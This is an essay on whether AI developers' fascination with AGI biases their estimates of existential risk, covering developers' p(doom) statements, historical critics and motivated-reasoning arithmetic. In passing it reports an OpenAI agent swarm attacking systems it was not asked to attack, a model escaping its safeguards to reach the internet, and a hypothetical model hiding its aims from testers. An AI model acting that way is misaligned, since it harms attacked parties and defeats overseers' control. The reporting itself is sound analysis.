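# AI developers' fascination with AGI and their judgement of existential risk

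## The developers, the risk and the estimates in dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI, are trying to build it. Many of their founders, executives and researchers (developers, for short) have wanted to build it since they were young, and some of them also say that it could kill everyone. Some critics think that this fascination, a lasting attachment to computing or to the idea of AGI for its own sake, distorts developers' judgement of the danger. Others think that developers exaggerate the danger because it makes their work look more powerful. Both criticisms concern developers' public estimates and statements, which are harder to compare than newspaper lists suggest.

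Definitions of AGI vary. OpenAI defines it as a system that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. That is a higher bar than matching humans. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its leaders and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, spoke openly of AGI's arrival. There is no agreed test for whether they were right. Superintelligence means a system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a January 2026 essay that AI would soon be "better than humans at essentially everything", as quoted by Semafor in *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*.

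An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), uses "catastrophic" only for disasters that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but still allow recovery, such as the Black Death. An existential catastrophe allows no recovery, but it need not kill anyone, since a stable totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove would also count.

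A developer's risk estimate, informally called p(doom), is the probability he or she gives that AI will cause such a catastrophe. Nobody can calculate it from past frequencies, and no scientific method yields it, as Axios points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field who puts the chance at 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that anyone who offers such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". Some people use "doom" to mean that every human dies, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Because the estimates rest so heavily on judgement, developers' temperaments and motives can influence them, which is why the psychology of developers is worth debating.

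### Three questions inside one number

Anyone who gives a figure for existential risk from AI has taken a position, knowingly or not, on three technical questions. How capable will AI systems become, and by when? How hard is it to make them pursue the goals their makers intend, which researchers call the alignment problem? What happens if alignment fails in a very capable system?

Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, distinguishes losing control of superintelligence from the deaths that could follow. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) quotes him on both. If people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects that "we will permanently lose control of it", and if that happens, "most people could die". He is fairly confident about the loss of control ("expect") and more guarded about the deaths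 ("could"). He gave no probability that superintelligence will arrive or that alignment will stay as weak as it is, so the two statements do not give a p(doom).

Written as arithmetic, the risk along this route is a product:

P(catastrophe) = P(very capable systems) × P(alignment fails, given such systems) × P(catastrophe, given that failure)

One hypothetical developer thinks superintelligence is 90 percent likely within some period, a failure of alignment 20 percent likely if it comes, and catastrophe 60 percent likely if alignment fails. Another puts these probabilities at 30, 60 and 60 percent. Both arrive at a 10.8 percent risk of catastrophe, although the first thinks superintelligence is much more likely to arrive in that period and alignment is much more manageable. Enthusiasm for AGI could therefore push the total in either direction, because it might lead a person to overrate the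 chance that superintelligence arrives soon, which raises the total, and to underrate the difficulty of alignment, which lowers it.

A sceptic can also dispute a single factor. Vermeer (2025), in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, argues that it would not be easy for a rogue AI to cause human extinction. This objection applies only to the third question.

The product covers only disasters that begin with a failure of alignment. Grey and Segerie describe two other causes, misuse and systemic risks. In misuse, a system may work as designed but help someone who wants a biological weapon. Systemic risks, such as a gradual concentration of power, can arise without any single person or system being at fault. A developer who counts all three kinds of disaster as doom should give a higher figure than an equally worried colleague who counts only alignment failures.

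### What developers have said

The best-known statement on the risk is a one-sentence warning that the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed in 2023, as Down To Earth recounts. Vermeer, who misdates it to 2024, reprints the text, which holds that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", as it should be for pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to whole societies. The statement gives no probability and commits its signatories to very little about likelihood, so someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could sign it in good faith.

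Amodei has given several figures for the risk, though he has lately turned against giving them. In July 2023 he told an interviewer from Fortune (2023) that he guessed things would go really well, with a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". At a conference in September 2025 his interviewer asked for his p(doom), a term he said he hated, and he answered 25 percent. Axios, in *Amodei on AI* (2025), defines the term as the probability that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei himself spoke of a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they would go "really, really well". These figures leave no room for a middling outcome, so he probably did not intend a careful division of the possibilities. The range of 10 to 25 percent that journalists now attribute to him seems to combine figures he gave on separate occasions.

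A year later, Anderson Cooper of CNN asked Amodei for the percentage chance that AI kills all humans, and Amodei declined to give one. He said that a flat 10 percent sounds like "a roll of the dice", but that "the chance of something going wrong is very low" on the right paths and could be higher than 10 percent on the wrong ones (The Tribune, *Chance that things go wrong*). That November, Amodei (2026) similarly wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices.

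Although the risk depends on choices, it can still be expressed as a single number. If r is the risk on the careful path, s the risk on the careless one, and q the chance that the world takes the careful one, the overall risk is qr + (1 − q)s. If r were 2 percent and s were 40 percent (both invented), an overall risk of 10 percent would correspond to a q of about 79 percent. Amodei's answer roughly covers r and s but omits q, which would reflect a developer's faith in his own company and its influence. The blogger thezvi also criticised his value for r in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complaining that Amodei asserts more than he argues that careful work makes the risk small. Thezvi added that Anthropic's strategy of leading the field in order to raise its standards makes sense only on that view.

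Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the same company, was much more specific. In September 2026, supporting a colleague who had just resigned in protest, he wrote that AI could kill all humans and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", as quoted in Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*. He also wrote that "the risk from present models is low", as Gaydio reported; his worry was superintelligence that arises when AI systems build smarter versions of themselves. Hubinger's figure is a minimum for human extinction within ten years, while Amodei's 25 percent covers a vaguer and possibly much wider class of outcomes with no date attached, so readers cannot tell from these numbers which man is more pessimistic.

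Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, is the usual example of a low estimate. He regards any figure as a wild guess but considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Readers can't derive an estimate from this comparison without knowing how likely he thinks a nuclear holocaust is. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in 2025 that he was optimistic about p(doom) scenarios and also that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high". Presumably he expects people to respond to the danger in time, in which case his optimism, like Amodei's, is based more on a prediction about people than on one about machines.

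| Developer | Date | Figure or phrase | Outcome and period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | 2023 | "a global priority"; no figure | Extinction; no period | Vermeer, Down To Earth |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | July 2023 | "maybe 10% or 20%" | "this will go wrong"; no period | Fortune |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | 2025 | "actually pretty high"; no figure | "p(doom) scenarios"; no period | Axios |
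| Elon Musk, xAI | By September 2025 | As high as 20% | p(doom), in the reporter's words; no period | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 17 September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly"; no period | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | ">10%" | AI kills all humans; within a decade | Outlook India |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2026 | "very low" on the right paths, possibly above 10% on the wrong ones | "something going wrong"; no period | The Tribune |
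| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | Undated; in print September 2026 | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | p(doom), in the reporter's words; no period | Axios |

### Warning and building in 2026

In 2026 developers went beyond estimating the risk and began to ask for slower AI development. In July, hundreds of employees of AI companies signed a call for a slowdown, according to Down To Earth. In early September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

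Days later, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that gave two reasons for slowing the growth of AI capabilities. He wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His other reason was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a swarm that was just as poorly aligned but more capable could take over the internet through a network of hijacked machines and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The world could recover from that, so the argument needs a further step to reach an existential risk. Amodei only outlines this step, saying that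 the damage would keep growing as the systems became more powerful.

Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators. *Could AI kill humans?* (Hindustan Times) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit them too. Musk posted that Amodei was right. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, and adds that President Trump refused. All this took the labs about nine hours on one Saturday, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The endorsements were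 brief, though, and *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* (Outlook India) cautions that neither Altman nor Musk accepted the whole plan.

The developers then showed some restraint. *Is AI development outpacing human control?* (Business Standard) reports that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after one of them got round its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. It also reports that on 30 November Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes a trial measure under which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on improving later models. Also on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed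 limits on how far superintelligence may surpass human intelligence.

In early December 2026, the leading developers were asking for limits on a technology they were still developing, though somewhat more slowly than they could. OpenAI had begun to release GPT-6 Astra nine days before Altman endorsed a slower pace, and by late November it had released two more models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, eleven days before it announced its delay, and its smaller-scale research is continuing during the delay, according to UA.News in *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei still rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he expects great benefits from AI and partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build it first.

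A person can estimate the risk as high and build anyway, so the estimate and the decision need separate explanations. Amodei ties his decision to his estimate. He writes that he believes safe AI is possible and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", so whether he stops when he should depends on how well he judges the risk. After xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025, Musk said that AI would most likely turn out to be good, and that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it would not, because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". An offhand remark is weak evidence about Musk and even weaker evidence about other developers, but the reason he gives is that he wants to be there, which has no bearing on how probable a bad outcome is. Attachment to the project might change the estimate, the decision to build, both or neither.

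## The claim that early fascination shapes developers' judgement

Critics often complain in passing that developers are too much in love with AGI to judge its dangers. Spelled out as an argument, the complaint has four premises:

1. Many developers formed a strong attachment to computing or to the idea of AGI early in life.
2. The attachment affects their risk estimates.
3. It lowers them.
4. Criticism and new evidence do not correct the error.

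The conclusion is that developers' risk estimates deserve less weight than their expertise would otherwise earn them.

Biographies can support the claim that some developers formed an early attachment, but they can't show that many did, because biographers write about famous developers. Showing that the attachment affects risk estimates would require comparing developers who have it with developers who don't, ideally with the same knowledge and financial stake. Even then, a difference might have another cause, such as an optimistic temperament that makes people both enjoy computers and expect good outcomes. Psychological experiments can show that wishes sometimes influence judgement, which makes an effect on developers plausible but doesn't show that it occurs.

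The direction of the effect needs separate evidence, since enthusiasm for AGI can raise a developer's estimate of existential risk as well as lower it. The best evidence on whether developers fail to correct for that early influence would be a record over time of what a developer believed, which objections they encountered, and whether the belief changed.

Someone who accepts only that many developers have the attachment and that it affects their estimates should rely on those estimates less, but has no reason to adjust them up or down. If they also accept that the attachment lowers the estimates, they have a reason to suspect that the danger is greater than developers say. The premise about correction rules out the possibility that years of argument among colleagues have already removed the bias. All four premises can be true and still matter little if the attachment only lowers an estimate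 from 12 percent to 11. People can also easily overrate a chain of plausible steps. A reader who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together only about 41 percent.

### Gadget worshippers and compulsive programmers

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), questioned the motives of people who automate things in his book *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964). He considered the study of automata a legitimate part of curiosity, but he criticised the "gadget worshiper", an engineer or organiser of engineers who is impatient with people because they are undependable and delights in mechanical subordinates that never talk back. Wiener suspected that such people also wanted to escape responsibility for dangerous decisions by leaving them to machines, though he conceded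 that this motive was hard to establish in any particular case.

Wiener is therefore an awkward precedent for the claim about fascination. His gadget worshipper wants power and a way to avoid blame, while a child who loves computers for their own sake is closer to the curious investigator he defends. His writing on nuclear war is more relevant. Nobody had experience of a war in which both sides used atomic weapons, so any estimate of the destruction was conjecture. Wiener noticed that people who predicted the least damage could pose as patriots, and that generals, admirals and missile companies would lose much of their purpose or their market if such a war was plainly self-destructive. Today's critics similarly say that people have to guess about AI because there is no track record, and that some of those guessing have a lot to lose. In Wiener's example, though, they stood to lose jobs and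 customers, not a childhood dream. He also thought that only a very careful study of society would reveal a remote danger of human extermination before it arrived, so even an engineer with no attachment to machines could miss it.

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, described something much closer to fascination. *Science and the Compulsive Programmer* (1976), an excerpt from his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, portrays young men who worked at a computer for twenty or thirty hours at a time and slept on cots beside it. Weizenbaum wrote that compulsive programmers treat the problem as an excuse to spend time at the computer, while professionals treat programming as a means to an end.

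Some of the habits that Weizenbaum described would distort a person's judgement of risk. His compulsive programmer chooses grand, vaguely defined projects and can keep believing that they require knowledge only of computers. He often abandons a project when he would have to learn something else. He is most excited when his program goes wrong and seems to be out of his control, because he made it himself and is sure that he can master it. If his time on the machine is running out, he makes a series of substantial changes without recording them. Someone who thinks this way would probably underrate the alignment problem, since he would see a loss of control as another bug that he was about to find.

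Weizenbaum also had a theory about why such people do not learn from their failures. In an earlier version of the argument, published in Partisan Review, Weizenbaum (1975) compared the compulsive programmer to a gambler who is certain that he will win and has boundless faith in his own cleverness. Borrowing from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, he argued that many scientists protect their beliefs as believers in magic do, by explaining each awkward fact with another ready-made hypothesis. His example was researchers who held that human thought is simple underneath and reported that their experiments confirmed this. Weizenbaum objected that a real test would involve looking for evidence that could prove them wrong, such as how people behave in grief.

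Weizenbaum granted that not every hacker was pathologically compulsive, but he also wrote that he saw "no discontinuity" between the compulsive programmer's motives and those of modern scientists and technologists generally. This extended his criticism from some young men in computer rooms to whole professions. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976), John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, asked Weizenbaum to name a compulsive programmer or two, or else to say how many of the staff and graduate students at MIT's two computing laboratories were compulsive. The request was fair, because a vivid description can persuade readers that a type of person exists without showing how common the type is.

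The two men also attributed motives to each other. McCarthy's draft review of the book had linked it to the politics of the new left and to a struggle over academic appointments at MIT. In his letter *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum called the remark about appointments "bizarre and absurd", complained of "argument by irrelevant political association", and attributed one of McCarthy's misreadings to McCarthy's own preoccupation with power. McCarthy then proposed a public debate that would, if possible, leave out the intellectual sources of their views. His list of topics still included whether compulsive programmers exist "in a significant sense", a question that evidence could settle.

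### From compulsion to conflict of interest

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, made a charge that is easier to check because it is about money and careers. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) named conflict of interest as one cause of scepticism about the danger. He wrote that people whose careers, funding, reputations and stock options depend on the unobstructed development of AI find it very hard to accept that their product may be unsafe. He compared them to tobacco companies, which assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and to oil companies that rejected concerns about the climate. He did not list childhood fascination as a cause, but he did include two general biases, people's tendency to think that misfortune is less likely to strike them and their tendency to read new information as confirming what they already believe.

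He does include a motive that would work differently from fascination. Borrowing an idea from the researcher Seth Baum, he suggests that some people reject the prospect of superintelligence because it threatens their sense of their own worth. An expert who is proud of his intelligence might therefore deny that superintelligence is coming, while a fascinated one longs for it and believes it is near. Both could estimate the risk as low, the first because he doubts that very capable systems will arrive and the second because he expects them to be safe.

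The comparison with tobacco does not fit the heads of today's largest AI companies very well. Three of them signed the 2023 warning about extinction, while tobacco companies issued no such warning in the years when they were calling cigarettes safe. A conflict of interest could still have a subtler effect, such as leading someone who would otherwise put the risk at 50 percent to put it at 25, and nobody could detect that from the estimate alone.

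### What the founders wanted when they were young

Some well-known developers seem to have developed this fascination early. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, has long stated on his home page that his main goal since about age 15 has been to build a self-improving AI smarter than himself and then retire. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has often told interviewers that he bought his first computer at about eight with his chess winnings, and he was designing commercial video games in his teens. Sam Altman learned to program a Macintosh at eight, according to Tad Friend's 2016 *New Yorker* profile.

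Only Schmidhuber's story is about AGI from the start. Hassabis says he was already wondering how minds work when he was a boy playing chess and writing games, and he may have been. But many people who programmed early, as Altman did, went on to write software that had nothing to do with AI. Interviewers also look for this kind of detail. They ask a founder who has become famous for AI about his first computer, and he is likely to remember it as the start of his interest in AI.

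The bigger gap is the lack of evidence about people with similar childhoods who did something else. If 80 percent of AI developers loved computers as children, but so did 80 percent of other programmers, this would not distinguish the developers. And if the researchers most worried about extinction had the same childhoods as those least worried, early fascination could not explain why they disagree. A handful of biographies cannot settle either point, because they cover only people who went into AI and succeeded.

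### Yudkowsky's account of his own error

The most detailed first-person evidence comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found AI alignment research and as a teenager meant to spend his life bringing about superintelligence. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Raised in Technophilia*, recalls reading Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out* at age nine, which defended technology against people who predicted that the Earth would soon run out of resources. He came to see history as a long contest between the scientists and engineers who had raised living standards and the people who had opposed vaccination, anaesthetics and steam engines.

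Because he saw history this way, he assumed that anyone who told him technology has risks as well as benefits wanted either easy applause or an excuse to regulate technology out of existence. He was judging the warning by the sort of person who usually gave it, so he never had to consider whether it was true.

In 1997 or 1998 Yudkowsky got into a debate about molecular nanotechnology, the proposed construction of machines at the scale of molecules. Other enthusiasts were saying that defence against its misuse would be easy. He thought this foolish, and while arguing he noticed for the first time that the survival of intelligent life on Earth was at risk. He remembers thinking that he must have been "too emotionally attached to the benefits" to see it sooner. But he did not re-examine the conclusions he had reached in that state of mind, which included a plan to develop AI as fast as possible.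 As the premise about failed correction predicts, he kept the plan and changed only his reason for it, which was now to have AI before nanotechnology.

In a companion post, *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes an error he made about AI itself. He says he prized intelligence all the more because his parents kept telling him that experience mattered more. In 1996 he came across the idea of the Singularity, the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence transforms the world, and immediately wanted to create it. Someone later asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, since intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person. He took this as another attempt to belittle intelligence and concluded that a superintelligence would have to be supremely moral. Yampolskiy's catalogue of sceptical objections lists the same belief as "Superintelligence is Benevolence".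 If it were true, the alignment problem would hardly exist, so Yudkowsky's attachment to intelligence led him to expect far less risk. All four premises were true of him for some years.

However, it is a memoir that he wrote about a decade after the events to teach readers to reason better, and the story suits that lesson. He admits that he does not really remember how he missed the danger. He also does not blame his upbringing. Pournelle's book repeatedly warned that in space one careless mistake with a pressure suit is fatal, and Yudkowsky thinks his own personality led him to absorb the hopeful parts and ignore the rest. If he is right, the important cause may have been a temperament he already had, and removing the books would have changed little.

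People with no special love of technology also overlook catastrophes. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post remembered learning at school that global warming might well kill everyone, and then noticing that the people around her who believed this seemed to assume things would turn out all right. One comment is weak evidence, but it suggests a simpler explanation for what Yudkowsky missed, which is that most people, whatever they read at nine, may find extinction hard to take seriously.

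Yudkowsky's later history complicates the argument further. He became one of the most pessimistic people in the field, and in 2025 he and Nate Soares published a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The same upbringing came before both a very low estimate of the risk from superintelligence and a very high one. The obvious reading is that he had a bias and criticism eventually corrected it. Another is that part of the fascination survived and now pushes his estimate up. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Yudkowsky lists how his views on intelligence had changed by 2008, and says that he still saw it as "the lever that lifts worlds". A person who believes this will expect a superintelligence to be enormously powerful, which is comforting or terrifying depending on whether he also expects it to be good.

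### Awe as a reason to continue

Other developers have described an attraction that led them to continue despite a danger they could see. According to a 2023 New York Times report reprinted in The San Juan Daily Star, when people asked Geoffrey Hinton how he could work on technology that might be dangerous, he used to paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer, who led the wartime laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. Hinton would say that people who come across something "technically sweet" simply go ahead with it. The report adds that he no longer says this, and he has since become one of the best-known people to warn about AI.

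Hinton's old answer gave a reason for working on the technology without denying the danger, so it is poor evidence that fascination lowered his estimate of the risk. Fascination might have done so indirectly. In his original remark, at his 1954 security hearing, Oppenheimer went on to say that people argue about what to do with such a thing only after they have had their technical success. Someone who works in that order may have no considered estimate of the risk until late in the project. In the same interview, Hinton also consoled himself with what he called "the normal excuse", that somebody else would have done the work if he had not (quoted in Fortune, 2023). The appeal of a problem and the belief that one is replaceable are separate reasons, and two remarks are too little evidence to decide which of them kept him working through several decades of research.

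Hugo de Garis was more explicit. He led a group at Utah State University that was trying to build artificial brains, and he believed that their distant successors, which he called artilects, might be trillions of trillions of times more intelligent than people. In *The Artilect War* (2001), he asks why he does not stop when the consequences frighten him so much, and answers that the prospect of building godlike creatures fills him with "a sense of religious awe" and drives him on. He thought that artilects might one day exterminate humans as casually as humans swat mosquitoes. In a related essay, *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, he says that he can see no way to avoid a war over whether to build artilects, one that would kill enormous numbers of people, but that the work should not stop yet because artificial brains will be so useful for the next 30 years or so. He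 continued the work himself, and a later paper lists him as director of the "China-Brain Project" at Xiamen University.

Awe plainly did not make de Garis think the danger was small. If it affected his estimate, it more likely made the danger look larger, which is the opposite of the effect critics have in mind. He got his vast numbers partly by extrapolating the shrinking of computer circuits. He calculated that if the trend lasted until 2020, a memory chip could store each bit on a single atom, but chips in 2020 came nowhere near this. Colleagues had already accused him of assuming that enough memory and computing power would produce intelligence by themselves. Because the thought of building gods moved him, he may have found such figures easier to believe than they did.

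### Fascination among other motives

Developers can want AGI for reasons that have nothing to do with fascination, and most of these reasons would lead them to act in the same way. One way to tell the reasons apart is to ask what else would satisfy the person. Someone who wants money would be content with any business that paid as well. Someone who wants fame would be content with the credit for another great discovery. Someone who wants power is harder to satisfy, because somebody else's AGI would be a defeat. Those who hope that AGI will cure ageing would be just as happy if biologists did it first. Someone who wants to do good should drop the project if convinced that it would do harm, as Amodei says Anthropic would. A fascinated person wants AGI itself and might be happy to watch another company build it. Musk's remark that he would like to be alive to see it happen sounds like fascination,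 although he also owns a company that is competing to build it first.

Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google who campaigns against the harms of technology, has given a widely repeated account of what AI executives say in private about their motives. The blogger Hampton quotes the account from Harris's conversation with the podcaster Steven Bartlett in *The most important summary of Tech Lord motivation for A.I*. Harris relies on an unnamed friend who had interviewed many of the top people at AI companies. The friend reported that, when pressed, these people fall back on the claims that the outcome is determined, that digital life will inevitably replace biological life, and that this would be a good thing anyway. The friend thought their underlying motive was "an emotional desire to meet and speak to the most intelligent entity" they had ever met.

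If accurate, that is fascination in nearly pure form. But the words are the friend's summary of many conversations with different people, so no executive is on record as having said them. In the same few minutes, Harris also mentions most of the other motives: owning the world economy, making trillions of dollars, keeping AGI out of the hands of somebody worse, and living forever. Even if all of this is true, it doesn't show which motive matters most, or whether it is the same one in each person.

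Harris's other story has the same weakness. He had heard that a co-founder of one of the most powerful AI companies was asked to imagine a 20 percent chance that everyone dies and an 80 percent chance of utopia, and replied that he would clearly speed up and go for the utopia. Bartlett said he had heard almost exactly this from a friend, about the founder of what may be the biggest AI company. The two accounts might describe different founders, or a single conversation that both men heard about separately, in which case Bartlett's story doesn't confirm Harris's. The founder also takes the 20 percent as given, so his reply may show that he is reckless, but it doesn't suggest that he underrates the risk.

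Harris also cites Musk, who, unlike the others, is named and has a public record. According to Harris, Musk told Joe Rogan in an interview that he had decided he would prefer, in the worst case, to be there when it happens. Musk's remark after the release of Grok 4 was milder. He said he had "somewhat" reconciled himself to a bad outcome. If Harris had that remark in mind, he kept its gist but made Musk sound more resolute than he was. The private conversations were relayed by an unnamed friend, so Harris's account of them may be at least as inaccurate, and nobody can check it against a recording.

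## Motivated reasoning and how it could move a risk estimate

If Harris's friend was right, some AI executives long to meet an intelligence greater than their own. Something would still have to connect that longing to their risk estimates. The usual explanation is motivated reasoning, which means seeking or weighing evidence differently depending on whether one wants its conclusion to be true.

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. They search their memory for supporting facts and rules. They don't notice that they are using only part of what they know, or that a different wish would have brought different facts to mind. But they believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits", and if they can't find a respectable justification,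 they usually accept the unwelcome conclusion.

This limit suggests that the bias should be largest where evidence is scarcest. An engineer with fifty years of records on a type of bridge can't easily convince himself that its failure rate is lower than the records show. AI has no such records, and clever people have published arguments on every side, so a developer who wants a low risk estimate can find a good justification for it, as can someone who wants a high one. Kunda's theory therefore allows for a large bias in estimates of existential risk, although it doesn't show that there is one.

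Kunda also reviewed experiments on people who wanted to be right. Participants relied less on first impressions when they were told, before seeing the evidence, that they would have to justify their judgements to others. Telling them afterwards did not improve their judgements. A developer who forms his views on AGI at fifteen and first has to defend them in public at forty may be in a similar position to the participants who were told afterwards.

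### Explanations that resemble it

Wishful thinking is related to motivated reasoning but simpler. A wishful thinker expects a good outcome because it would be good, and doesn't build a case for it. If asked why AI will turn out well, a wishful developer may have little to say, while a motivated reasoner will have a long and possibly excellent answer.

The affect heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge a thing's risks and benefits by how they feel about it overall. Someone who likes nuclear power may rate it as both useful and safe without particularly wanting it to be safe.

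The planning fallacy is people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects overran. It can arise because they picture the steps of their plan and ignore how other plans turned out. A company that expects to solve alignment before it builds superintelligence could be underestimating how long alignment will take, even if nobody there is fascinated by AGI. The fallacy could also lead it to expect superintelligence too soon.

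People also rationalise decisions they have already made. Kunda describes research on cognitive dissonance in which people freely did something with foreseeable bad consequences and then changed their attitudes, apparently to avoid feeling like fools. Participants given a tranquilliser that suppressed their physical arousal did not change their attitudes, which suggests that discomfort caused the change in the others. A researcher who joins an AI company for the salary could likewise come to think the risk is small. Timing would help to distinguish this from the effect of childhood fascination, which should affect his estimate before he takes the job, while rationalisation should affect it afterwards.

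Finally, a developer might state a number he does not believe. His private messages or bets could reveal this, whereas a motivated reasoner believes his number and would give the same one in private.

Yudkowsky's teenage belief that a superintelligence would have to be moral fits motivated reasoning best, because he had an argument for it. Most cases would be harder to classify, because the same developer could easily like AI in general, have an overoptimistic plan and hold a well-paid job.

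### Where a wish can enter

A wish can affect someone's reasoning before they look at any evidence, because it can determine which questions they ask. A developer who asks what AGI could do for medicine will learn different things from one who asks how a model could fool its testers. What each learns may be entirely accurate, which makes this bias hard to spot from outside.

Motivated reasoning can also affect which evidence comes to mind. Kunda's example is a student who wants to succeed academically, remembers more of her successes than her failures, and then devises a theory about why her personality suits academic work. A developer could likewise remember the false warnings about earlier technologies and forget the accurate ones.

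People can check the evidence they find more or less severely. In one experiment that Kunda describes, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read two studies, one concluding that it deterred crime and the other that it did not. They criticised the methods of the study they disagreed with more harshly, on respectable grounds such as a small sample or a missing control. In another, Kunda and a colleague had people read a study that linked caffeine to the progress of a serious disease. Heavy coffee drinkers who read that caffeine made the disease worse listed fewer strengths in the study's methods than people whom the finding did not threaten. They still recognised that some parts of the study were stronger than others, but they rated every part a little lower.

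The last point at which motivation can bias a risk estimate is when someone decides to stop looking for evidence. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski called this "freezing". A person reasons in much the same way whatever he wants, but stops at a point that suits him. In an invented example, a company has a test that a safe model passes 90 percent of the time and a dangerous model passes 30 percent of the time. Its new model fails twice and then passes. If the team decides that the two failures were botched runs and stops at the pass, it will read the pass correctly but think that the result favours safety by 3 to 1. If the tests were independent and the team counts all three, the results favour danger by about 16 to 1.

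Careful thought can be biased, so developers can't rule out bias by saying that they have thought about AI risk for longer and more carefully than their critics. Kunda describes a study in which people read arguments for and against raising the drinking age to 21. Those who cared more about the issue thought harder about the arguments on both sides, but a larger share of their thoughts about the opposing arguments was hostile. They also already held more extreme opinions, so the study only suggests that effort and bias can go together.

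### The arithmetic of unequal weighing

Odds make it easier to see how biased checking would change a risk estimate. A 10 percent chance of catastrophe is odds of 1 to 9. Under Bayes' rule, each new finding multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the finding is if a claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose that a developer who starts at 10 percent learns two things. Researchers catch a model hiding its aims from its testers, which he ought to consider four times as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Then a new training method works well, which he ought to consider half as probable if catastrophe is coming. Even-handed updating gives:

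1/9 × 4 × 1/2 = 2/9, or about 18 percent

Now suppose that he finds the first result unwelcome and discounts it by raising its ratio to the power 0.5, which turns the 4 into a 2:

1/9 × 4^0.5 × 1/2 = 1/9, or 10 percent

He has looked at both findings and agreed that the first is evidence of danger, but his risk estimate is the same as when he started. This would probably feel balanced to him. If he had never seen the first, unwelcome finding, his estimate would have dropped to about 5 percent, so avoiding evidence can distort an estimate more than discounting it does.

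The same bias can raise an estimate. Someone who expects doom, and who discounts the good news about training in the same way, ends up at 24 percent. The differences grow if more pairs of findings like these arrive and everyone keeps to their habits:

| How the person weighs the findings | After one pair | After five pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Even-handedly | 18% | 78% |
| Discounts the alarming finding | 10% | 10% |
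| Discounts the reassuring finding | 24% | 95% |

These figures assume that the findings are independent, which is rarely true of evidence about AI. Ten papers may all describe the same weakness in the same few models. The gaps would then grow more slowly, but a developer's estimate could still stay at 10 percent for years while the evidence came to support a different one.

### Experiments on liking and fearing technology

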